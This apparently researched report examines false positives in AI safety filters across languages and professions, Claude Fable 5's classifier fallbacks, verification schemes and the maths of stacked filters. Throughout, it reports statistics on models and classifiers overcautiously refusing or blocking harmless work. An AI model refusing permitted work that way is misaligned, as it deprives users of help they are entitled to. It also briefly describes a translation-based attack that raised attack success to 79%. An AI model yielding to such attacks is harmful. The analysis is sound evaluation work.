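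The study's three authors also have a commercial interest, since they all hold positions at Tuteliq, a company whose work includes the kind of behaviour-based filter they favour. They tested no Tuteliq product, and they used public test cases and released their code, so other researchers can check the numbers. The results show that these filters have trouble telling hate from text that resembles it, but whether a behaviour-based filter would do better remains untested.

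### When a low false-positive rate is a bad sign

The large Qwen3Guard had its lowest false positive rate in Hindi because it seldom flagged Hindi messages, whether harmless or hateful. It flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi messages and 22.9% of the hateful ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In English it flagged 26.2% of the harmless messages and 91.4% of the hateful ones.

Individual native speakers judged the Hindi cases well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.92 (the average of the shares they got right among the hateful and the harmless cases). All three guard models had a ranking quality of 0.54 on the same cases, close to guessing. The toxicity classifier missed far less hate in romanised Hindi than the guard models did, but it flagged more than half of the harmless messages.

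A deployer who tracked only false positives could make the same mistake when upgrading a filter. Replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the large one would cut false positives by about 15 percentage points in both English and Arabic. In English, the share of hate caught would also rise, from 85% to 91%. In Arabic it would fall from 50% to 37%, so the larger model would produce fewer false positives there mainly because it flags fewer messages overall, both harmless and hateful.

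*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares filters on prompts that language models wrote in 13 language settings, without translation, based on rules from local AI regulations. A filter can have few false positives simply because it flags very little, so the paper singles out the lowest false-positive rates only among models that catch at least half of the harmful text. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost none of the harmless prompts but caught just 1% of the simplest harmful ones. The large Qwen3Guard flagged 6% and caught 44%, while PolyGuard flagged 22% and caught 67%. gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the relevant rule with each prompt, flagged 27% and caught 94%.

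These figures pool all 13 settings, so they describe how the filters generally behave outside English, not how they treat any one group. OpenAI's 1% partly reflects a mismatch of policies, because many of the rules concern duties in developing and running AI systems, which a general moderation service doesn't try to enforce.

### Both errors for the same speakers

Sabadin and colleagues attribute false positives and missed harm to the same cause, so they expect both to affect the same communities. Their main example is PolyGuard in Arabic. It flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic cases, the highest rate of the eleven languages, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, almost three times its miss rate in any other language except Hindi. The miss rate is good evidence of weaker protection, but the false-positive rate is less convincing because PolyGuard's false-positive rates didn't differ between languages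 by more than chance would explain.

*HaloGuard 1.0* contains a clearer case, though it presents the case mostly as a problem of false positives. It reports results by language group for its two models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Language group | Harmless flagged, 0.8B | Harmful missed, 0.8B | Harmless flagged, 4B | Harmful missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
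| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The last two group names are probably too broad. The published averages are consistent with a table covering the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public benchmark that the developers also used. The benchmark's only Indic language is Hindi, and its only Southeast Asian language is Thai. If so, the smaller model flagged about two-thirds of harmless requests in each of these languages, roughly three times the English rate. It also missed more harmful requests in them than in any other group. The larger model produced somewhat fewer false positives but missed more harmful requests than the smaller one in both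 languages.

False-positive rates in the other languages compare better with English than the accompanying text suggests. The developers describe them as four to five times the English rate, but the English figure they use, 4.3%, is the smaller model's rate on a different set of benchmarks. The English rate in the same table is 22.1%. Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean are about level with that, and the European languages have lower rates.

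Nobody has yet explained the Hindi and Thai results. The developers say these groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But their own breakdown shows even smaller shares for the European languages (26.7%), the Arabic-script languages (27.7%) and the group with Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), where the problem is much less severe. Non-Latin script can't be the whole cause either, since Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean are also written in non-Latin scripts.

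The two studies' results for Hindi seem to conflict. Sabadin and colleagues found that guard models flag romanised Hindi less often than other languages, while HaloGuard flagged Hindi far more often. The studies used different filters and tasks, and presumably different scripts, since machine translation normally produces Devanagari. A deployer with users in India would need to test Hindi in both scripts.

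Guard models also make different kinds of errors in African languages. Azime and colleagues tested them in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each local scenario, they had a language model write harmful and harmless requests, which three native speakers labelled. In a scenario about fake charities in the Congolese city of Goma, the harmless request asks how to register a charity there, and the harmful one asks for a phishing email that poses as the UN refugee agency. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly erred by missing harm, while the others erred more often by flagging harmless requests. Nearly half of the guard models scored at or below 53.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Guessing would score about 50%, since the two kinds of request are roughly equal in number.

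Commercial chat models made far fewer errors of both kinds when asked to label the same requests as safe or unsafe. A specialised guard model is therefore not always the better choice for these languages, even though it usually needs less computation.

Missed harm can have severe consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which Amnesty International found that Meta's moderation systems failed to detect content targeting the Tigrayan community during the war in northern Ethiopia. They also cite AfriHate, a project on hate speech in 15 African languages, whose researchers describe both a lack of moderation in the Global South and censorship there triggered by keywords taken out of context.

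Better native data may narrow these gaps. Zhao and colleagues trained their own guard model partly on prompts they generated in each language. Its F1 on the simplest prompts was between 0.95 and 0.99 in all 13 settings. However, the same process produced the training and test prompts, and most of the languages have plenty of text, so this doesn't show that the method would work for a language with little text, such as Wolof.

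### False refusals by the chat model

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured chat models' own refusals. They took a harmful English prompt, replaced the dangerous words with a labelled gap (such as "illicit substance"), translated the rest, and filled the gap with either harmful or harmless words. The resulting pairs of prompts differ in little but intent. The table shows their results for six open chat models, with the last two columns averaged over up to 60 languages.

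| Chat model | Harmful English prompts answered | Harmful translated prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B almost never answered a harmful request, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless ones as Qwen. A model can therefore be safe in many languages without refusing many harmless requests. Qwen's advantage depends on the prompts, though. On a second set in 44 languages, built from more elaborate attack prompts, Qwen refused 17.0% of the harmless versions and GPT-OSS refused 45.1%.

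The absolute rates are probably too high. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers reviewed samples in 11 languages and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. So a model could, in principle, refuse about a third of these prompts without refusing any that the experts accepted as harmless. The contrast between models is more reliable, since all of them were tested on the same prompts. An average over dozens of languages also doesn't show which speakers receive the refusals.

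Training a model to refuse harmful requests in many languages can also raise its false refusals in those languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues trained a smaller Olmo model on their examples, the share of harmful requests it answered fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but its false refusals rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Further training on pairs of the model's own answers, with one in each pair marked as better, reduced false refusals only to 19.8%. With Apertus-8B, the same two steps took false refusals from 10.3% to 13.4% and then to 6.3%, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. A developer who adds multilingual safety training therefore has to measure its side effects on each model.

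Azime and colleagues came across false refusals in a commercial service when some of the chat models they were using to grade other models' answers blocked the task. Claude Fable 5 rejected 12 of 350 safe items in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected none of 823 safe items in either condition.

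This is rare evidence from a complete commercial stack, but it doesn't show which layer rejected the items. Anthropic's filters may have blocked them, or the model may have declined them. The judge also has to read another model's answer to grade it, and that answer may have triggered some of the rejections. The researchers stopped using Fable 5 early because it rejected so many items, so the sample is smaller than planned.

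A user writing in a low-resource language may also get no useful answer even when nothing has refused the request. Azime and colleagues found that models often replied to African-language prompts with garbled, incomplete or irrelevant text. On a 100-point scale of language quality, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 in English and 8.4 in the African languages. A garbled reply to a harmful request can be mistaken for a safe refusal, which makes the model seem better protected than it is. When the request is harmless, the user gets no help, and the failure may not show up in a count of refusals. Refusal counts are also unreliable in these languages because an existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 out of 100 on F1, while one that the team trained on African languages scored above 90.

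### Models that are less safe in English

Early studies suggested that chat models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages other than English. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages raised the success rate of attacks on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%.

Models don't always give more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial chat models, ten times each. A configuration is one model with one setting for how random its answers are. Twenty-two of the configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in the low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones.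 Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The number 22 overstates how widespread this is, because the study counts most models four times, once for each setting. The Grok and DeepSeek configurations appear to come from only about five models. On a second collection of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. Whether a model does worst in English can therefore depend on the prompts.

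Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it hadn't understood the questions, and found that just 2.2% of its responses showed incomprehension. Correcting for these responses changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B also answered harmful prompts more often in English in the template tests, so the reversal isn't limited to Grok and DeepSeek.

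These results concern the chat model's own refusals of harmful requests, and they do not contradict the guard models' weak results in Arabic and Hindi. They also do not show how the chat model handles harmless requests. A model that refuses more harmful requests in Bengali than in English may be better at recognising harm in Bengali, or it may refuse more of everything. In the second case, Bengali speakers would get more false refusals, and only a test with harmless Bengali prompts could reveal this. Such a test should send each prompt several times, because the models' responses to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

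## Specialist users, fallback models and verified access

A person's profession can affect their false-positive rate as much as their language does. Toxicologists routinely write about poisons and network defenders about attacks, so their harmless messages resemble the text that safety filters look for.

Anthropic's first-generation *Constitutional Classifiers* raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But they flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Working chemists don't type exam questions, so the 26% doesn't predict how often they would be flagged, but it does show that the average is a poor guide to how the classifiers treat advanced chemistry questions.

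### Claude Fable 5 at launch

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead.

The biology classifier was broad by design. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, models of Fable's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore routed most requests about biology or chemistry to Opus as a fallback. It wrote that its priority was a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly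 broad safeguards."

Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, according to Anthropic's early data, but almost all biologists' sessions could still be blocked. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry and 95% of those fell back, they would add only 2.85 percentage points to the overall rate, so it could stay below 5% even with some cybersecurity fallbacks.

Outside testers found much higher rates on science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from organisations that had tried to evaluate the model. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, used 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects.

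| Test material | Who ran the test | Share refused or sent to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tests of economically useful tasks | Artificial Analysis | about 8%, mostly science questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | Artificial Analysis | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks with checkable results) | The benchmark's evaluators | about 35% |
| MMLU, eight subjects | Unsigned | 36% |
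| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | nearly 100% |

Benchmarks contain more science than most people's conversations do, so none of these rates describes a typical user. They are probably closer to what a specialist would experience.

Vals AI also scored the model in two ways, once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed the score on its overall index, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. That drop comes from questions that Fable's stack refused and Opus then answered correctly, so the stack must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

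In the unsigned test, Fable 5's stack blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The stack blocked nothing in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The headline finding is that the stack blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions on each, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

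The stack also blocked none of the 15 computer-security questions, although Vals AI found that nearly all cybersecurity questions were refused. The most likely explanation is that MMLU's questions cover concepts, while Vals AI's are closer to requests for the model to carry out security work.

The test counts all of its blocks as false positives, but by Anthropic's account most were not, because the company "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked." The giraffe question fell within a safety margin that temporarily covered nearly all of biology.

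Later in June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic thus responded to the jailbreak by adding another source of flags when users were already complaining about too many.

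### The August and September changes

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. Its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe benign uses in detail. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, then retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. They also checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

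Fallbacks could drop by 85% without helping any professionals. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model. Suppose that 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks came from everyday questions and 15 from researchers. Letting through all the everyday questions and none of the research questions would produce an 85% reduction, and researchers would account for all the remaining fallbacks.

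Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported the figure as a fall in biology-related fallbacks generally. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second description, the figure doesn't cover researchers. When Anthropic announced more support for scientists in August, it confirmed that those in biology and chemistry would still have to use Opus-class models for now.

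The published 85% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer mistakes, because it combines the effects of two changes that reduce fallbacks. Anthropic narrowed the margin, and it says the classifier also got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

The same problem affects the cybersecurity figures for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. Anthropic said Claude Code users could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous cyber safeguards, and it also presents this as 60% fewer false positives. But part of the drop comes from a new rule that lets anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5's policy was to block those requests, so allowing them doesn't correct a classifier's mistake.

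According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code while defenders usually have it. Anthropic blocks these searches even though it knows that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. The company also chose a wider safety margin than it uses for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessors.

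One test in the system card is closer to specialists' daily work than exam questions are. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from the traffic of two older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. The test depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as defensive, the question on which people and filters disagree most.

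The system card also reports how often the models refused benign requests about sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused 0% through the programming interface (API) and 0.34% on Anthropic's consumer site, Claude.ai, while Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.59%. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The false-positive rate of the whole stack would also include the classifiers that cause fallbacks. The 0.34% seems to be a side effect of the site's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Those instructions also raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%.

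Anthropic kept the basic arrangement for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions in their field.

### Releasing early with a blunt filter

Anthropic argues that the alternative to a broad biology filter was to hold Fable 5 back for "weeks or months". This is plausible, since the narrower classifier arrived about two months after launch. Waiting for it would have kept other users, such as programmers and accountants, on Opus for those two months without helping the biologists whose questions fell back to Opus anyway. TechSpot reported a similar argument from an Anthropic representative, who acknowledged that some harmless queries would go to the older model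 but called the approach "the most viable" of those considered.

The argument is strongest for those first two months and weakens the longer a profession has to wait, because colleagues in other fields keep moving to better models. It also assumes that only biology requests fall back, which Anthropic's safeguards don't reliably ensure. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so an accountant working for a drug company could plausibly trigger one with a spreadsheet.

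Some of the people these filters need to stop also appear to be scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is the company's account of its own enforcement, and it doesn't show how many harmless scientists a filter must block to stop one dangerous one. But it is a reason not to exempt people from the filters just because they work in a laboratory.

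pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting, at a launch that had promoted the model for drug discovery. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), posted in November, a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix and started on it, but the safeguards stopped the work.

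That block looks like a mistake, because Anthropic tells users that they can patch known issues with its generally available models, and a one-line fix to the engineer's own code clearly seems to qualify. The engineer also complains that they can't test whether public attack code could work against the product. Anthropic restricts such testing on purpose, since an attacker would ask for the same thing. A better classifier could have let the fix through, but the engineer could get Claude's help with the attack test only if Anthropic changed its policy or approved the account.

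The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Criminals can use it too, as noted in the post. When such a model handles a task well, blocking a stronger one from doing it protects nobody and slows the defender down. Anthropic's case depends on tasks that only the strongest models can do, but a filter that stops one-line fixes also blocks work well outside that category.

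### What a flag costs the user

A flag can lead to anything from a short pause to the loss of an account. The drawbacks listed in the table are for a user whose request was harmless.

| Response to the flag | What the user experiences | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and pause | The conversation stops until the user edits the message or chooses another model | Time, and guessing what to reword |
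| Fallback | A weaker model answers, with a notice | A possibly worse answer |
| Refusal | No answer | The whole answer, and perhaps an automated job that depended on it |
| Human review | A person may read the flagged conversation | Privacy |
| Suspension or ban | No access to the account | All work on the service, including work that no filter had flagged |

Fallback is much gentler than refusal, but how gentle depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 still came second among all the models that Vals AI had tested. Longer tasks suffered more. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam that it completed alone, compared with 17.6% when the safeguards had diverted work to Opus. The gap is only a rough measure of the cost, because the diverted tasks were different ones and may have been harder. (The published numbers don't quite fit together either.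 With 35% of tasks diverted, the combined pass rate should be 21.0%, not the 22.0% reported.)

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents, gives a cleaner comparison. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, including tasks that fell back to Opus. Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. The average loss of five points would come entirely from the tasks where the safeguards intervened. Opus may be just as good for users who ask simple questions. People with hard problems in the filtered subjects lose the most, and they were also the most likely to want the stronger model.

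One flag can also affect later messages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the app stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation after a fallback. The user can switch back manually, but the flagged request remains in the conversation and may trigger the same classifier again. Counting flagged messages would therefore understate how many answers come from the weaker model. At launch, Anthropic counted affected sessions instead, which doesn't show how much of each session the weaker model handled.

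Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns no answer, only a code for why it stopped. In the unsigned MMLU test, which ran Claude Code from scripts, each block appeared as an error. The test's write-up warns that one error could halt a larger job with several agents. If a harmless question about cell biology were flagged, a researcher could lose an overnight run.

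Flagged requests can also cost users money. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests in biology but not in cybersecurity, and the answer from Opus costs extra, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing. Anthropic limits the charge for blocked requests to categories with low false-positive rates. But a toxicology question that policy sends to Opus may not count as a false positive, so a toxicologist could pay for blocked requests even in a category with a low false-positive rate.

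People can review conversations only if they are stored. At launch, Anthropic required all traffic on models of Fable's class to be kept for 30 days, with a log of every time a person accessed the data. It said the data would help it find false positives as well as attacks. That helps wrongly flagged users, though everyone else's conversations were kept too. By September, eligible business customers could use Fable 5.1 without retention.

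### Who can get verified

Verification programmes give approved users a more permissive set of safety filters. In principle, this lets a deployer keep a wide safety margin for unverified users without blocking known professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, under terms updated in October 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
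| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Each tier has security conditions. For Defense Access, organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they won't be allowed to use long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of the team's work. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government.

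These conditions are reasonable for tools that can break into computers, but they exclude some people whose work is harmless. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester can't get the tier designed for penetration testing. A small testing firm with neither an accreditation nor a recent credit for finding a vulnerability must have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers. Free-plan users can't apply. An approved firm still needs separate permission to use its access for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

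Identity checks exclude others. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* calls for an original, undamaged and unexpired government photo ID and a phone with a camera. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper documents or student cards. It accepts IDs from "most countries", so some applicants with valid documents will be refused. A refugee with only temporary papers would also fail, however good their security work was.

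Data retention has been another obstacle. In an earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic said that organisations with a zero-retention agreement weren't eligible. Under the October terms, organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. The engineer who wrote in November that applicants forfeit such exemptions was describing a rule that Anthropic had already relaxed. Applicants without an exemption still have to accept retention, which may be impossible for a company that has promised its customers that their data won't be retained.

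The engineer also complained about the two-day wait. That is short for a permission that lasts, but a developer halfway through a security fix needs an answer in minutes. Applying in advance would avoid this delay, but that option favours security teams, who can expect to need access, over general developers who run into a vulnerability once a year.

Biologists have had fewer options. In September, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1, and the first participants had only just joined Anthropic's programme for life scientists. Anthropic had expanded the programme by November. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. In its description of the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Neither programme is much help to a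 toxicologist who works alone or a student whose university hasn't signed up.

Anthropic warns that even after a user is approved, its safeguards may still wrongly block work that the user's access tier allows. Access to cybersecurity tools leaves the biology filters in place, so a person who protects a vaccine laboratory's computers may have trouble with both the cybersecurity and biology filters. On many business products, an administrator must also turn on the access for the right group of users. Until then, an approved specialist will see the same blocks as before.

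Verification can thus lower a profession's average false-positive rate while leaving some of its members no better off. Suppose a stack of filters blocks 20% of the harmless messages from 100 security specialists, who all send the same number. If 70 of them get verified and their rate drops to 2%, the average falls to 7.4%. The other 30 still have 20% of their harmless messages blocked, and they are disproportionately freelancers, newcomers and people whose documents don't qualify.

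### Appeals and account penalties

A user who thinks a Fable classifier has wrongly flagged a request can send feedback, edit the message or apply for verification. Feedback may improve a later classifier, but it doesn't get Fable to answer the original request. Banned users can submit an appeal form, which Anthropic passes to its safeguards team. The company's help pages on fallback and identity verification don't explain whether repeated flags count towards a ban, which matters to people whose work triggers flags every day.

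A change to Anthropic's privacy policy, due to take effect on 8 July 2026, mainly concerns Claude accounts flagged for possible fraud, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*. The owners of these accounts may get a chance to appeal with an identity document instead of facing an immediate ban. This is kinder than banning them first, but someone without acceptable papers could be shut out of both verified access and this kind of appeal.

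Anthropic's identity page gives no figures for how many bans it reverses. A reversal rate would help only alongside the numbers of bans and appeals. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of the owners appeal, and reviewers restore 25. The reversal rate is 50%. If the reviewers are always right, 25 of the appealed bans were wrong. But nobody has checked the other 950 bans, so the share of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 2.5% to 97.5%. Reviewing a random sample of those 950 would narrow that range. The sample would also include people who never appealed because they couldn't read the form or didn't have the right document.

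## How uneven errors combine across layers

A toxicologist or a speaker of African American English (AAE) usually faces more than one filter. If several layers each flag one group's harmless messages more often, the gap between groups in the overall false positive rate depends on how the system combines the layers' decisions and how much their false positives overlap within each group.

### Gaps and ratios under the two rules

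Suppose four independent layers each flag 1% of group A's harmless messages and 2% of group B's. Under the any-flag rule, the stack blocks $1-0.99^4$, or 3.9%, of A's messages and $1-0.98^4$, or 7.8%, of B's. The gap between the groups grows from one percentage point at each layer to 3.8 points for the stack. When rates are low, the stack's rate is close to the sum of its layers' rates, so the gaps also roughly add. B's rate remains about twice A's because it is twice A's at every layer.

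If the layers have different ratios, the stack's ratio is roughly

$$\frac{F_B}{F_A}\approx\frac{\sum_i f_{i,B}}{\sum_i f_{i,A}}$$

The stack's ratio is an average of the layers' ratios, weighted toward the layers that flag the most. A layer that flags many messages can therefore hide the effect of a very unequal one. If one layer flags 0.1% of A's messages and 1% of B's, its ratio is ten. If a second layer flags 3% of each, the stack blocks 3.1% of A's messages and 4.0% of B's, a ratio of 1.3. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out.

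Under the confirmation rule with independent layers, the rates multiply, and so do the ratios:

$$\frac{F_B}{F_A}=\prod_i\frac{f_{i,B}}{f_{i,A}}$$

If two layers each flag 5% of group A's harmless messages and 10% of group B's, their errors are independent, and a message is blocked only when both layers flag it, then 0.25% of A's harmless messages and 1% of B's are blocked. B's rate is now four times A's instead of twice, though the gap between them has shrunk from 5 percentage points to 0.75. A third such layer, if it also had to flag a message before it was blocked, would raise the ratio to eight.

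That multiplication depends heavily on the layers being independent. The table applies the earlier two-layer formula to the same pair of layers, with the same correlation in both groups.

| Rule | Correlation | A's messages blocked | B's messages blocked | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | – | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Any-flag | 0 | 9.75% | 19% | 9.25 | 1.9 |
| Any-flag | 0.2 | 8.8% | 17.2% | 8.4 | 2.0 |
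| Confirmation | 0 | 0.25% | 1% | 0.75 | 4 |
| Confirmation | 0.2 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Confirmation | 0.5 | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Karne's pairs of monitors typically had a correlation of 0.2, though at lower flag rates. Even a correlation that small lowers the ratio from 4 to 2.3, so real confirmation stacks probably don't multiply ratios by much.

### Which result is fairer

If the confirmation rule still catches enough harm, it is the fairer of the two here, because both groups get far fewer false positives and the gap between them is smaller. With independent layers, out of 10,000 harmless messages from each group, the any-flag rule blocks 975 of A's and 1,900 of B's, while confirmation blocks 25 and 100. The ratio of B's false positives to A's is lower under the any-flag rule, at 1.9 against 4, so a deployer who looked only at the ratio would prefer that rule even though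 it blocks 1,800 more of B's messages.

The ratio matters more when the total number of false positives is fixed. Suppose the deployer adopts confirmation and then lowers the thresholds until the average false-positive rate is back at 1%, with equal traffic from both groups. At a ratio of two, A's rate would be 0.67% and B's 1.33%. At a ratio of four, they would be 0.4% and 1.6%, so the higher ratio would mean more blocked messages for B. Confirmation could also hurt group B if the extra harm that gets through is mostly abuse aimed at its members.

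The ratio between two groups' rates also depends on whether it compares blocked or allowed messages. If 3.9% of one group's messages and 7.8% of the other's are blocked, the second group's block rate is about twice the first's. The shares allowed through are 96.1% and 92.2%, a ratio of 0.96, which looks almost equal. The gap is 3.8 points either way. A deployer should report the gap, the ratio and both groups' rates.

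### Fair layers, unfair stack

Two layers can each have the same false-positive rate for groups A and B, yet together produce different rates for the two groups. Suppose each layer flags 2% of each group's harmless messages. If the layers flag the same messages from A but entirely different ones from B, a stack that blocks anything either layer flags will block 2% of A's harmless messages and 4% of B's.

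| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first layer | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged by the second layer | 2% | 2% |
| Flagged by both | 2% | 0% |
| Blocked under the any-flag rule | 2% | 4% |
| Blocked under the confirmation rule | 2% | 0% |

An audit of each layer alone would find no disparity between groups A and B, but the rule the deployer chooses for combining the layers determines which group is worse off. B has twice A's false-positive rate under the any-flag rule, while all the false positives fall on A under the confirmation rule.

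This could easily happen with language filters. Group A's harmless messages might trip both layers through the same few identity terms, while group B's might trip a word list through slang and a guard model through unfamiliar grammar. The possible difference grows with the number of layers. Five layers that each flag 1% of each group's harmless messages could together block 1% of A's and 5% of B's.

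Overlap can also come from differences between people. Suppose each layer flags 2% of the harmless messages from every member of group A. In group B, each layer flags 20% of the harmless messages from one member in ten and none from the rest. Both groups average 2% per layer. If the layers are independent for each person, two of them under the any-flag rule block 3.96% of A's harmless messages and 3.6% of B's, but a tenth of B's members have 36% of theirs blocked. A lower stack rate for one group may therefore mean that a few of its members bear nearly all of its false positives.

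### What the theory of fair composition proves

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, were the first to study systematically whether fair parts make a fair whole. They mostly use a standard called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision must have similar chances of each outcome. If $p_u$ and $p_v$ are two people's chances and $D(u,v)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how different they are, a classifier is fair when

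$$|p_u-p_v|\le D(u,v)$$

One of their examples is college admission, where a student needs at least one yes. The mathematics is the same for a stack in which a message needs at least one flag to be blocked. Run a classifier twice with independent randomness, and the difference between two people's chances of at least one positive result becomes

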